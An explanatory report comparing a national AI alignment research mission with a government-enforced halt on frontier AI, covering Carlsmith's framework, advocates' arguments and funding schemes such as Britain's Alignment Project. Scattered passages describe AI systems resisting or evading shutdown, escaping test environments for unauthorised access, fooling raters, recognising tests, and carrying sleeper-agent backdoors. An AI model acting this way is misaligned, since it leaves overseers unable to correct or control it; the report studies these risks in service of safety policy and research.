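# A national mission on AI alignment, compared with halting AI development

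## Superintelligence, alignment and the two responses

Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it as of December 2026, but several companies are trying to, and some of their researchers think it could kill everyone. People who take that danger seriously disagree about what governments should do. Some want a national alignment mission, a large government-led programme whose stated goal is to solve alignment. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, even when it is more capable than they are. Supporters model the mission on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and Apollo, which put people on the Moon. Others want a halt, meaning a government-enforced stop to the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

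The idea of a mission has no founding text. The mission and the halt are each a family of related proposals, and many people want some of both.

### What people are afraid of

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith works at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, but writes on alignment in his own name. He counts an AI as superintelligent if it is far better than any human expert at basically every cognitive task where there is room to be better, which excludes games like noughts and crosses. That level is well below the most powerful AI anyone could ever build, and he thinks people should aim for it and then get the AI's help with what comes after.

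Carlsmith wants to avoid loss of control. He says an AI has "gone rogue" when it does things like resisting shutdown, misrepresenting its abilities, escaping from the environment it runs in or acquiring resources without permission, and neither its user nor its designer intended this. Loss of control is the extreme case, in which rogue AIs become the dominant actors on the planet and people are sidelined or dead. This could happen without a single plot. Many systems with unrelated aims could misbehave separately, even fight one another, and still collectively end up with all the power. Carlsmith expects such behaviour because power is useful for almost any goal, so a capable system can have an incentive to seek it even if its goal isn't malicious. He adds that people can make the problem worse by handing over power voluntarily. For example, an AI that already does most of a lab's security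 work is better placed to sabotage it.

### Why alignment is hard

To build a model, developers set up a neural network, which is a very large collection of adjustable numbers, and run a procedure that nudges the numbers so that the network's output scores better on some measure. At first the measure is how well the network predicts text. Later it is how people or other programs rate its answers, or whether its code passes a test. After an enormous number of nudges the network can write software, but nobody has written the rules it follows, and no line of the program contains its goal.

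Developers cannot set a model's goal directly. They choose the examples and the scoring, and training produces whatever model parameters happen to score well. Suppose one model tends towards helping its user and another tends towards getting high ratings. As long as helping is the best way to get a high rating, both models give the same answers, so training cannot distinguish them. Their answers diverge later, when the second model becomes able to fool the raters.

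Developers also cannot determine the goal by inspecting the network after training. They can see every number in it, but the numbers are unlabeled, and researchers can so far interpret only parts of what a network computes.

That leaves watching how the model behaves, which has its own problems. A mismatch between a system's goals and its developers' intentions may stay hidden until the system gains more autonomy or capability, as Fortune (2026) noted in a report on AI researchers' worries. Models have also become good at recognising when they are being tested. A post on Anthropic's alignment research blog defends a trial-and-error approach with many overlapping safeguards, but acknowledges that it produces only a record of tests passed, not a principled argument that the model is safe. Reusing the same tests favours models that pass them for the wrong reasons, and some misaligned models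 would actively work to defeat the safeguards. The post still argues that half a dozen or so safeguards could probably be arranged so that no model in the relevant range defeats them all, and calls this the best option available if capabilities keep advancing at the expected speed. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about that condition.

Superintelligence also poses a further problem, because the people checking the system are less capable than it is. Developers can fix a bad result on a weak model with some retraining, but a bad result on a superintelligent model may leave nobody able to retrain it.

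Carlsmith counts alignment as solved if people have built superintelligent agents, can safely get the main benefits from them, and have not lost control. He does not require perfect motives, permanent safety or a low alignment tax. The alignment tax is the performance, time or money lost by making a system aligned (it is negative if alignment makes the system more useful). If the tax is high, a careful developer can solve the problem in Carlsmith's sense and still be overtaken by a careless rival with an unsafe system.

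### Carlsmith's three factors

In the third essay of a series on alignment, Carlsmith offered a simple model of the whole problem. Every developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful AI it has built so far, and a safety range, the most powerful AI it could build safely. The job is to keep the frontier inside the range. Three things decide whether that happens, and he calls them security factors. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, defines them as follows:

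- Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely. It widens the safety range.
- Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how much risk a given kind of development carries. It shows where the edge of the range is.
- Capability restraint is the ability to steer and hold back development when safety requires it. It keeps the frontier from crossing the edge.

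He compares this to an expedition into a dark cave where patches of slime release poison gas when touched. Safety progress is a heat lamp that melts the slime harmlessly, risk evaluation is a weak flashlight, and capability restraint is the willingness to stand still until the lamp has melted the slime.

A national alignment mission is a way to make safety progress, while a halt is a form of capability restraint. Both need risk evaluation, which is a separate task, because somebody has to judge whether a mission has succeeded or whether it is safe to end a halt.

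The two responses are partly complementary, because safety progress takes time and restraint provides it. Carlsmith thinks this holds even if AI systems end up doing most of the alignment research, because it still matters how long they have to do it. But the extra time helps only if it is used well, and people disagree about how to use it. The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-standing research group on AI risk, believe humanity should not attempt alignment at all at its present level of intelligence. As Carlsmith describes it, their plan is a global pause, followed by the enhancement of human minds, with the enhanced humans taking up alignment later. The halt they propose is therefore not meant to give more time to the research a mission would fund today. Carlsmith supports serious effort on restraint but rejects the advice to more or less give up technical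 safety work for it, even assuming that alignment is difficult.

The responses also aim at different outcomes. Carlsmith distinguishes solving the alignment problem from avoiding it, which means not building superintelligent agents. A mission aims to solve the problem, while a halt would keep avoiding it, as everyone is doing now. He calls safety without the benefits of superintelligence "costly non-failure", and he would accept it if necessary. That safety might not last, because the benefits people give up might include superintelligent help in keeping later systems safe.

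Governments matter here because there are many developers, and a single company can restrain only itself. If it has a lead (the time by which one company or country is ahead of its nearest rival), it can use that time for safety work, but only until the lead runs out. If it drops out of the race, the others will carry on. Slowing everyone down takes a collective arrangement, and Carlsmith regards regulation within one country as more hopeful than agreement between countries. Between countries, nothing plays the role that a national government plays between companies.

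### Pause, prohibition, pacing, programme

Public debate conflates four different proposals. A pause is a halt that ends on a set date or when a set condition is met. A prohibition is a legal ban on developing superintelligence, either permanent or lasting until stated conditions are met. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, for example, calls for a ban until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Pacing means limiting how fast frontier AI advances without stopping it. A research programme, even one as large as a national mission, adds people, money and computing power to alignment work but does not by itself limit what AI companies do.

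A pause "until alignment is solved" and a prohibition "until scientists agree it is safe" differ mostly in what they stop, though they can look like the same law. A pause on frontier training blocks the next model even if nobody would call it superintelligent, while a ban on superintelligence could leave much present development legal, depending on where lawmakers set the limit. Most halt proposals define the limit by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A compute limit weakens over time because of algorithmic progress, the improvements in method that reach the same capability with less training compute. Any such limit between rivals also needs verification, which means technical and inspection methods for checking that a country or company keeps an agreement on AI.

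Carlsmith points out that a halt is easiest to describe if it shuts everything down. But a halt meant to allow time for alignment research has to let that research continue, and if it is ever to end, someone must have the authority to approve the next step.

The people making the proposals also mix these categories. Senator Bernie Sanders said in September 2026 that he would introduce a bill combining two policies, a pause on AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Anthropic also combined two policies when it wrote in June 2026, in a passage quoted by The Decoder, that the world should have the option to "slow or temporarily pause" frontier development so that alignment research could keep up.

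### How this became a question for governments

The public argument began with an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technology, published it in March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter, which eventually had more than 31,000 signatories, called on all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for governments to impose a moratorium only if the labs would not act quickly. Much of the reaction treated the request as broader than it was. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), published days later, explained that the letter did not mean a ban on all AI research or on products already on the market. The letter also called for "robust public funding for technical AI safety research", so a small part of the mission idea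 was present from the start.

The pause did not happen. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reported that the labs were still pushing ahead six months later. By then, though, voters were expressing fears about AI in polls, the White House had obtained voluntary safety commitments from technology executives, and Britain was preparing a summit on frontier AI. Anthony Aguirre, who organised the letter, told Axios he was hopeful that the British process could slow AI development, a goal short of a pause. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the AI company Inflection, called the letter virtue signalling that damaged its authors' credibility with the developers they needed to persuade.

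In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement that ranked reducing the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. Meta's leaders did not. The range of signatories is probably so broad because the statement proposes no policy, so people who want an Apollo programme for alignment and people who want a ban on AI development can both sign it.

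AI in late 2026 is far more capable than GPT-4. In September OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most important open problems in mathematics, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The length of task that AI can reliably finish alone has been doubling roughly every four months, according to figures in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Automated AI research, in which AI systems do the research that produces better ones, is well under way. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August and at least collaborated on more than 90%, according to Dunya News' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). In February it led under 1%. Claude models did the grading and found no area of the work that ran entirely without people, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese account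 of the same figures.

Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic announced that summer, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight.

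Coxon's account was less dramatic than its reception. He had spent three years at the two companies, but only the last four months at Anthropic, and he told the Axios reporter Madison Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about where the race would lead: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also described models recognising tests as "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, which makes a financial motive hard to find, although he still held shares in OpenAI. His testimony is good evidence of what people inside the labs believe and of the pressure they feel, but not of a particular act of negligence. Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, backed him up and added that the company did not yet have a plan for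 aligning superintelligence.

The economics writer Noah Smith (2026) points out in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* that none of this was new. Hinton had left Google over similar fears in 2023, and several researchers had since left OpenAI and Anthropic with similar warnings. In a survey by Grace and colleagues (2024), which Smith cites, the median AI researcher put the chance of human extinction or something comparably bad at 5 to 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Smith says he does not know why this resignation got so much attention when the earlier ones had not. He suggests the mathematics result, the summer's hacking, or simply that AI had become so obviously smarter.

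Politicians and AI executives reacted within days. Sanders responded with his bill, and Barack Obama urged Democrats to concentrate on AI risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown, which the heads of rival companies quickly endorsed. President Trump resisted the idea when reporters asked him about it in mid-September. By September 26, Mills was reporting that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers had tens of thousands of security incidents under investigation.

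## The case for making alignment a national mission

Most of the politicians and executives who reacted to Coxon's resignation talked about slowing AI down. An older answer to the same danger is for the government to pay for the research that would make superintelligence safe. Its advocates have mostly written short essays and newspaper columns, each giving part of the argument. Put together, it has five premises:

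1. Superintelligence is likely, and nobody can stop it for long.
2. Alignment is unsolved but solvable.
3. Companies spend too little on it, because everyone shares the benefit and the research may never lead to a product.
4. A government can supply money, computing power, security and coordination that companies and charities cannot.
5. The country that solves alignment gains a lasting advantage.

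The argument for a mission requires that alignment is unsolved but solvable, that companies are not paying for enough research, and that governments have something to add. If any of these claims were false, a mission would waste money. The argument also requires a fair chance that someone will build superintelligence before the research is finished. It doesn't require the stronger claim that nobody can stop superintelligence, which supports a different conclusion, that governments should fund a mission instead of a halt. A lasting advantage over other countries would make a mission more appealing, but the argument doesn't depend on it, because preventing a catastrophe would be worth the money even if every other country got the results for free the next day.

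### The claim that superintelligence is coming anyway

Samuel Hammond, an economist at a technology think tank, called for a mission in Politico in May 2023. He filled in the details a week later in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). Hammond expected training costs to keep falling as data centres installed newer chips, so he thought somebody would build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any cognitive task a person can) unless there was an "implausible, world-wide crackdown on AI research". He cited forecasters' prediction, which has held up well, that 2026 would bring a weak form of AGI, a single system that could compete with a typical college graduate on most tasks.

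A University of Chicago sociologist, writing in Salon the same month, called a pause "compelling but politically infeasible" because software is hard to regulate and there was so much profit in AI. Two years later, Judd Rosenblatt, who runs AE Studio, a software consultancy that also does alignment research, made a similar argument in *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* (2025). Rosenblatt agreed with David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, that halting AI would be like "ordering the tides to stop".

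The political reason has weakened the most. In 2023 the labs ignored the call for a pause, but by the autumn of 2026 the heads of several labs were endorsing a slowdown, and a senator had promised a bill to ban superintelligence. Hammond's point about costs suggests that a permanent ban would get harder to keep over the long run, but a ten-year ban would still give researchers that time to work on alignment.

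The case for preparing holds even if a halt is possible. Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger on AI risk, would prefer a global pause, ideally lasting decades, to give people time to work on alignment or on enhancing human intelligence. But in *Against SURA* (2026), he also wants a plan in case nobody achieves one. The most safety-minded companies might then have a lead of two or six months, which they would have to spend on alignment research using AI systems close to superintelligence. He thinks this would be dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better option in that situation. Alexander is relying on companies and does not propose a national programme, but his reasoning also applies to one. The less sure people are of getting a halt, the more they should want to do the research beforehand.

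### Unsolved but solvable

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, complained in a 2023 essay that almost nobody was working on the problem. He estimated that there were about 300 technical AI safety researchers, compared with perhaps 100,000 machine learning researchers. About seven of OpenAI's roughly 400 employees were on its team for aligning superhuman systems.

The quality of alignment research bothered Aschenbrenner more than the number of researchers. Some were doing abstract theory that had little to do with real models. Others were trying to reverse-engineer neural networks, which he admired but thought too slow if AGI was close. The most plausible plan was to keep extending existing methods and hope that AI systems could eventually help with the rest. He thought it might work, but found it embarrassing that this was the best plan anyone had.

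He was still optimistic. He argued that the effort spent on alignment so far would not have been enough to build GPT-4, so its failure to solve alignment is almost no evidence that the problem is unsolvable. That inference is fair, but it only removes one reason for pessimism. His positive reason for optimism was that alignment had become an experimental science, in which researchers could test ideas on real models. He wanted billion-dollar projects with the ambition of the Moon landing or Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried covid vaccines into use. But vaccine developers could run a trial to find out whether they had succeeded, and nobody yet has an equivalent trial for a superintelligent system.

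Aschenbrenner's goal was only to get an AI to do reliably what its operator tells it. One reader objected that no AI could be aligned with all people, companies and countries because they want incompatible things, but Aschenbrenner's goal doesn't require that. The same reader's better objection was that believing alignment can be solved encourages companies to charge ahead before anyone has solved it. A government that announced an Apollo programme for alignment could easily make this worse.

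Aschenbrenner's head count is out of date. By November 2026, Herd and cousin_it (2026), in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, could describe "substantial money and effort" going both to alignment and to slowing AI down. Researchers also used to wonder how they would teach a machine human values, but models trained on vast amounts of human writing pick up a good understanding of them, according to researchers who spoke to Transformer for *No, alignment isn’t solved*. However, a model can understand human values without having them as its goals. Rosenblatt (2025), in *AI Is Teaching Itself Survival Instincts In Order To Escape Human Control*, described a model that rewrote its own code to avoid being shut down, even after it was explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown.

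In the hardest case Aschenbrenner imagined, a future model, "GPT-7", designs its own successor and supplies an alignment method for it, both far too complex for people to check. This case is no longer remote, now that Claude leads about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research.

The argument also depends on a separate claim, that alignment can be solved faster with more money. The record of past research programmes is more relevant to that claim than anything Aschenbrenner wrote.

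### Why companies might underfund it

A company that develops an alignment method pays the full cost. If the method prevents a catastrophe, everyone benefits, including competitors who paid nothing. If the company publishes the method, those competitors can use it too. So the company has a reason to stop spending once further research no longer pays for itself, which may be well before everyone else would want it to stop. Economists call this a market failure, the usual justification for public funding of basic science.

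Some alignment research also has no obvious product. Hammond's example is interpretability, which means working out what a network is computing. OpenAI had just used GPT-4 to write explanations for all 307,200 neurons in the much smaller GPT-2. Only about 1,000 explanations accounted for most of a neuron's behavior, and most of those neurons were not very interesting. It might be better to build models that are easier to interpret from the start, but they would probably perform worse, and Hammond saw no company eager to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on one. Few outside researchers had access to large models or the computing power to study them.

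Rosenblatt and his research director, Cameron Berg, made a similar case about defence in *Can the U.S. Trust AI With National Security?* (Wall Street Journal, December 2025). They argued that the military needs AI whose objectives stay stable over long operations and whose shutdown procedures nobody can get around. Private labs optimise for commercial performance and leave such problems alone. Governments have long paid for cryptography and semiconductor security for the same reason.

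Many researchers agree that the effort is too small. In the 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues, 72% of 1,580 AI researchers wanted AI safety research to have higher priority. Alexander (2026) cites this figure in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* to show that the worry isn't confined to the companies. This doesn't mean a government should run the research, since companies could also spend more.

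Hammond went furthest, proposing that the government pay for "training runs with no obvious commercial value". Some would produce models much larger than any company could yet sell, so that people could see their dangers years in advance. Others would deliberately train models to behave badly, which he thought too risky for a private firm. GPT-4 had cost at most $200 million to train, so a few billion dollars would have put the government far ahead.

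That part of the plan is out of date. *How Trump can make AI safe*, Rosenblatt's call in the Las Vegas Review-Journal for a Manhattan Project for alignment, put spending on AI model training in 2024 alone at $200 billion. Even if the true figure was a fraction of that, a few billion dollars is no longer enough to preview AI years ahead. Hammond was also wrong that private firms would avoid some of the research because it was too risky. At Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a trigger sets them off, and found that standard safety training could teach the models to hide the behaviour better. This doesn't prove that companies do enough of such work.

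Hammond admitted that his project might create superintelligence by accident. If alignment is as hard as the pessimists think, he argued, then either we are "dead anyway" or the project will produce solid evidence for shutting everything down. He left out a third possibility, that the project causes a disaster that would otherwise have come much later or not at all. We are "dead anyway" only if nobody can stop superintelligence, so Hammond's version of the mission depends on that strong claim, while Alexander's does not.

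### The negative alignment tax

Rosenblatt's most distinctive argument is that the alignment tax can be negative, meaning that aligning a model can make it more capable. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to train a model on people's ratings. Developers train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer, then train the first model to give answers the second one scores highly. Researchers developed the method to make models less toxic and dangerous, but the big labs adopted it mainly because it made models much better at tasks and conversation. Anthropic wrote in 2022 that its alignment work improved the capabilities of large models.

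One example is enough to show that safety doesn't always reduce performance. Rosenblatt makes this modest claim and concedes that not every technique will have a negative tax. But he also says that alignment is not a burden "on balance", which one example can't establish. RLHF is also a poor example for this broader claim, because it works where people can tell a good answer from a bad one, while a mission is meant to prepare for systems whose work people can't judge. Aschenbrenner had already made this complaint about RLHF in 2023.

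Evidence from AE Studio itself suggests that this kind of training may have only shallow effects. Berg and Rosenblatt (2025), in *The Monster Inside ChatGPT*, reported that twenty minutes and $10 of extra training were enough to make GPT-4o produce fantasies about America's downfall and about killing ethnic groups. The extra training may have created these tendencies instead of exposing them, but either way it undid the model's alignment quickly and for little money.

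Rosenblatt lists ten more papers in support. About half describe ways to get more correct answers in subjects like mathematics, planning and factual recall. In one, a model learns mathematics better by criticising wrong solutions than by imitating right ones. In another, a model repeatedly recombines and refines its own draft answers. Most companies would call this capabilities research, and if it counts as alignment, the tax is negative almost by definition. Another paper is about reducing the tax imposed by RLHF, which makes models lose some of their earlier abilities. As he describes them, none of the papers tests a method on a model that is hiding its goals. Labs also tend to adopt profitable techniques, so anyone who looks at what labs use will overestimate how often the tax is negative.

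The bigger difficulty is that a negative alignment tax undermines the case for public money. If alignment makes products better, companies will fund it themselves, as they did with RLHF. Rosenblatt and Berg argue that alignment research accelerates capabilities, but also that labs neglect important parts of it because they "lack commercial importance". Both can be true if the benefit is too distant or uncertain for a company, or also goes to its competitors, as happens with a lot of basic science. But then the advocates need examples of neglected research that later proved valuable, and RLHF was never neglected for long. Hammond's position is more consistent, because he expects some safety research to make models worse and wants the state to fund it for that reason.

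### What a government would add

Hammond's project would make the leading companies disclose their plans in confidence, agree on safety rules, and work together on alignment. It would also build government data centres with no connection to outside networks, let outside scientists study the insides of large models, and train models for the government's own use.

Hammond also proposed three levels of control, borrowed from biological laboratories. Low-risk work could continue as before. Anyone building a model somewhat more powerful than GPT-4 would have to disclose the plan, accept safety tests and outside audits, and keep the model's parameters private. Every leading model of 2026 is well past that level. The largest training runs could happen only in government data centres, with a limit on training compute that might have to fall as methods improved. Hammond presented his project as the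 alternative to a pause, but it would have stopped private companies from training the most powerful models on their own premises.

In a national mission, the government would supply money, computing power, coordination and security. The case for government money and computing power was the most convincing in 2023 but is now the least convincing, because the companies have so much of both. A government can still pay for work they choose not to fund. The case for coordination and security has held up better. No company can order its rivals to share their plans, and the hacking incidents of summer 2026 suggest that the labs can't always contain their own models. Public coordination also has a precedent. When American chipmakers fell behind Japan's, Congress put nearly $1 billion into a joint research project with industry, according to an article in Lawfare.

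Unlike Hammond, Rosenblatt wants to spend public money on many neglected and unconventional approaches at once, expecting nearly all of them to fail. He points out that jumping genes, continental drift and artificial neural networks all began as fringe ideas. These are all ideas that turned out to be right, so they don't show how often fringe ideas succeed. The strategy can still make sense if one success is worth far more than all the failures cost. But somebody has to recognise the success, which is hard because a method that seems to work on today's models may fail on a much more capable one.

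AE Studio stands to gain from public funding, since it specialises in neglected approaches to alignment and advertises its research to government as "ready to contract". Rosenblatt may still be right about where the gaps are, but this interest is a reason to be more sceptical of his estimate of what public money would achieve.

A government could respond to a real market failure with regulation instead of a mission. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, wanted the government to require strong safety precautions and outside evaluations for the most advanced models, so that companies would have to work out alignment themselves. Rules like these make developers pay for research that their own products need, but they do less to support research that no particular developer needs yet, so the case for direct funding is stronger there.

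### The promise of a lasting advantage

The claim that a country needs alignment to get any advantage from superintelligence is hard to dispute. The Center for AI Policy's *You Can't Win the AI Arms Race Without Better Alignment* (2024) compares a misaligned superintelligence to a missile that explodes on the launch pad. If China built one first, it would not have won anything.

Rosenblatt goes further, claiming that America can achieve "lasting technological dominance" by solving alignment first. His own account of China makes this doubtful. He writes in the Las Vegas Review-Journal that China's strategy is to replicate Western advances, and he and Berg warn that Chinese intelligence has already penetrated American labs. An alignment method consists of ideas and code, which are much easier to copy than a data centre. America might even want to give the method away, since a misaligned Chinese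 system would endanger Americans too.

Rosenblatt and Berg also suggest that China is ahead in taking the problem seriously. They cite an $8.2 billion national AI fund and official language about AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable". The fund is for the AI industry in general, so it is weak evidence of concern about alignment. The argument is probably most useful politically. Rosenblatt was writing for an administration that disliked talk of AI safety, but found that conservatives in Washington were willing to discuss the risks on their merits. Competition with China gives them a reason to spend money even if they doubt that AI could kill everyone.

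### Alignment first, or both together

Advocates disagree about whether a mission should also build more powerful AI. The sociologist in Salon wanted an international project that stayed "laser-focused" on safety, because it might otherwise become another project advancing AI capabilities. Hammond wanted the government to build the most powerful models in the world and master them, as the Manhattan Project had mastered the bomb. As this report uses the term, only the first proposal is clearly an alignment mission.

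In a single column, Rosenblatt begins with "solving alignment first" but ends by asking for a Manhattan Project that "prioritizes capabilities and AI alignment". He borrows the idea from a congressional commission that wanted such a project to build AGI. The two goals are compatible if the alignment tax is negative, meaning that good alignment research produces more capable models. But an alignment mission on his model would then also speed up the development that people fear.

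By July 2026 his firm, AE Studio, had stopped distinguishing between winning the race and making AI safe. Its *Media & writing* sums up a Wall Street Journal piece from that month, *How to Beat China and Make AI Safe*, by saying that the two "are the same problem". Alignment is supposed to improve capability while "cordoning off dangerous knowledge". That phrase seems to refer to work that Anthropic was willing to do with the firm on confining such knowledge to modules that developers can switch off. This could make models harder to misuse, but it doesn't determine what a model will do with the knowledge it keeps.

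Other opponents of a ban want different policies, such as the regulation and security that a columnist recommended in Townhall's *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026). Among people who worry most about superintelligence, the choice has become less stark. Herd and cousin_it debated at length whether to fund alignment or efforts to slow AI down, and by the time they published, each had persuaded the other on many points.

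## What a national alignment programme could consist of, and what governments fund now

Advocates of a mission usually compare it to famous projects but say little about how it would work. Those projects had little in common except their size. A government would have to decide what to buy, who does the research, who sets its goals, how much to keep secret and how to tell whether the mission has succeeded. Some governments already fund alignment work, but with a tiny fraction of Apollo's budget.

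### Four ways to organise a mission

| Model | Who does the work | Who chooses the goals | Secrecy | How people know it worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central laboratory (Manhattan Project) | Scientists and contractors at secret government sites | Military and political leaders | Very high | The bomb explodes |
| Broad civil programme (Apollo) | A civilian agency with companies and universities | The president and Congress | Low | Astronauts land and come home |
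| Purchase scheme (Operation Warp Speed) | Competing companies | Officials who write the specification | Companies keep their trade secrets | The product passes a trial |
| Open grant fund | Researchers anywhere | Researchers propose, the funder selects | Low | Expert reviewers judge the results |

Alignment fits the last column badly, since nobody has a comparable test for superintelligence.

Chessen and Martell (2025) argued in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* that a national project to build AGI should be modelled on the Apollo programme rather than the Manhattan Project. Matt Chessen is a former diplomat now at the RAND Corporation, and Craig Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. Much of their reasoning also applies to a national alignment programme. They thought a secret military programme would concentrate power and make the public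 suspicious. As a warning, they cited American nuclear power, which by their count has killed 11 people in 70 years but lost the public's trust because people associated it with bombs and feared invisible radiation. Accidents like Three Mile Island presumably reduced trust too, so the example alone is weak evidence about the effects of secrecy.

Secrecy is also a drawback for alignment because a misaligned foreign system would endanger Americans too. America wanted to keep the bomb to itself, but a central alignment laboratory would have to share its best results abroad. The laboratory would still be useful for work that nobody should do in the open, such as studying a deliberately misaligned model. Hammond's isolated government data centres would suit this.

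Chessen and Martell's version of the Apollo model has a different weakness. They list seven goals, including spreading AI through the economy, collecting national data and building more power stations. Research on safety and security comes fourth. Kennedy gave NASA one goal and a deadline, but a programme with seven goals could meet six of them, leave alignment unsolved and still look like a success. Another of their goals, paying for technical approaches that companies neglect, is closer to what alignment researchers ask for, but they want it mainly so that China doesn't find a better route to AGI first.

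Operation Warp Speed left the work of making vaccines to companies. The government ordered hundreds of millions of doses before it knew which vaccines would work, so that manufacturers could start early. Sebastien Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur, proposed the same approach for AI in the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025). He drew on a workshop in which forecasters and policy experts doubted that the government could manage AI development directly, since the best researchers work for a few private labs. Under his plan, officials would set the targets and tests, coordinate computing power and protect the labs from spies. His target, however, was a system that could do ten years of machine learning research in one year, and many people want to delay automated AI research of this kind until alignment is solved.

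The same scheme could work for alignment if officials could specify what they wanted to buy. For example, they could promise to pay for a tool that reliably finds flaws testers have hidden in a model. Promising to buy an aligned superintelligence wouldn't make sense, because officials have no test for one to write into the contract, and if they used a bad test, they would have to pay any company that passed it.

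An open grant fund requires the least from a government and suits Rosenblatt's strategy of backing many approaches at once. It is less suited to large engineering projects, and a grant doesn't give anyone the right to look inside a company's newest model.

### What a government could pay for or require

Grants mostly pay for people, but many alignment experiments also need a lot of computing power. *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the example of an Anthropic method that translates a model's internal numbers into ordinary language. The method might explain why models behave unexpectedly, but it takes so much computing power that few universities could afford to use it.

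The United States has a small scheme that could help, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers and teachers computing power, data and training. Its pilot supported more than 600 projects in two years. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite an estimate that the private sector invests about $23,000 in AI for every dollar that goes to NAIRR. In June 2026 a House committee voted 29–0 for a bill to put the scheme into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). NAIRR serves AI research and education of all kinds, so a mission would have to reserve part of it for alignment or build something separate.

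Computing power is also less useful without a good model to study. Outsiders can freely examine only open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimates that these trail the most advanced models by about eight months, so academics with plenty of chips would often be looking for dangers in models that the companies had already replaced.

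Government access to frontier models could narrow that gap. Frazier and Rozenshtein suggest using the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. One section would allow a quarterly survey of the labs' most capable models, including those they use only internally. Another would let rival labs agree on safety measures with some protection from antitrust suits. IFP proposes going further by placing government staff inside the companies, where they could follow major research projects and see how managers handle risk. Neither arrangement would automatically help outside scientists, who would need separate permission to run experiments.

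Prizes suit problems where the sponsor can specify the goal but doesn't know who will reach it. IFP recommends them for verification technology. Its more ambitious proposal is a contest in which each team gets a small computing cluster and makes a mock agreement about how to use it. Teams could win money by breaking the agreement undetected or by proving that another team had broken it. This design might suit alignment better than an ordinary prize. One team could train a model to secretly misbehave and the others could try to find out how, which would at least test detection methods against an opponent.

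The bluntest option would be a law requiring AI companies to spend a fixed share of their staff or computing power on alignment. IFP, which describes pacing as a reallocation of effort, proposes a milder approach. A government centre would publish guidelines on how to divide resources between capability research and work on monitoring, control and alignment. It could also subsidise computing power for companies' alignment teams.

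A legal quota would be hard to enforce. Regulators would first need to know what companies spend now. Frazier and Rozenshtein couldn't establish what share of OpenAI's resources goes to alignment and related research, though they suspect it is small. Regulators would also need a definition of alignment research that a company couldn't satisfy by relabelling product work. Most definitions would include RLHF, which companies already pay for.

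### Britain's Alignment Project

The Alignment Project, a grant fund led by the UK AI Security Institute, is the clearest example of public money solely for alignment. The institute, a government body with more than 100 technical staff, launched the fund in July 2025 with just over £15 million. By the time the institute announced the first 60 grants, the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

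The British government provides only part of this money. The Alignment Project also lists Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and several charities and investors among its backers. Canada takes part through its AI Safety Institute and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, and Australia through its AI safety institute. The Chinese AI fund that Rosenblatt and Berg cited belongs in a different category.

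The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a board made the final choice. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. Recipients can also get advice from the institute's alignment researchers and access to cloud computing.

The UK AI Security Institute describes three of the projects, which have little in common:

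- LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building a system called Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, which should leave it with less reason to deceive anyone.
- Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues are applying the economics of incentives and information. They study how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users over time, and whether designers could shape it by choosing what the system remembers and forgets.
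- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on the training procedure itself. Current procedures can find a good model, but nobody can predict which of many possible models they will settle on. The Stanford method follows a known probability distribution, which might let developers steer training away from misaligned solutions.

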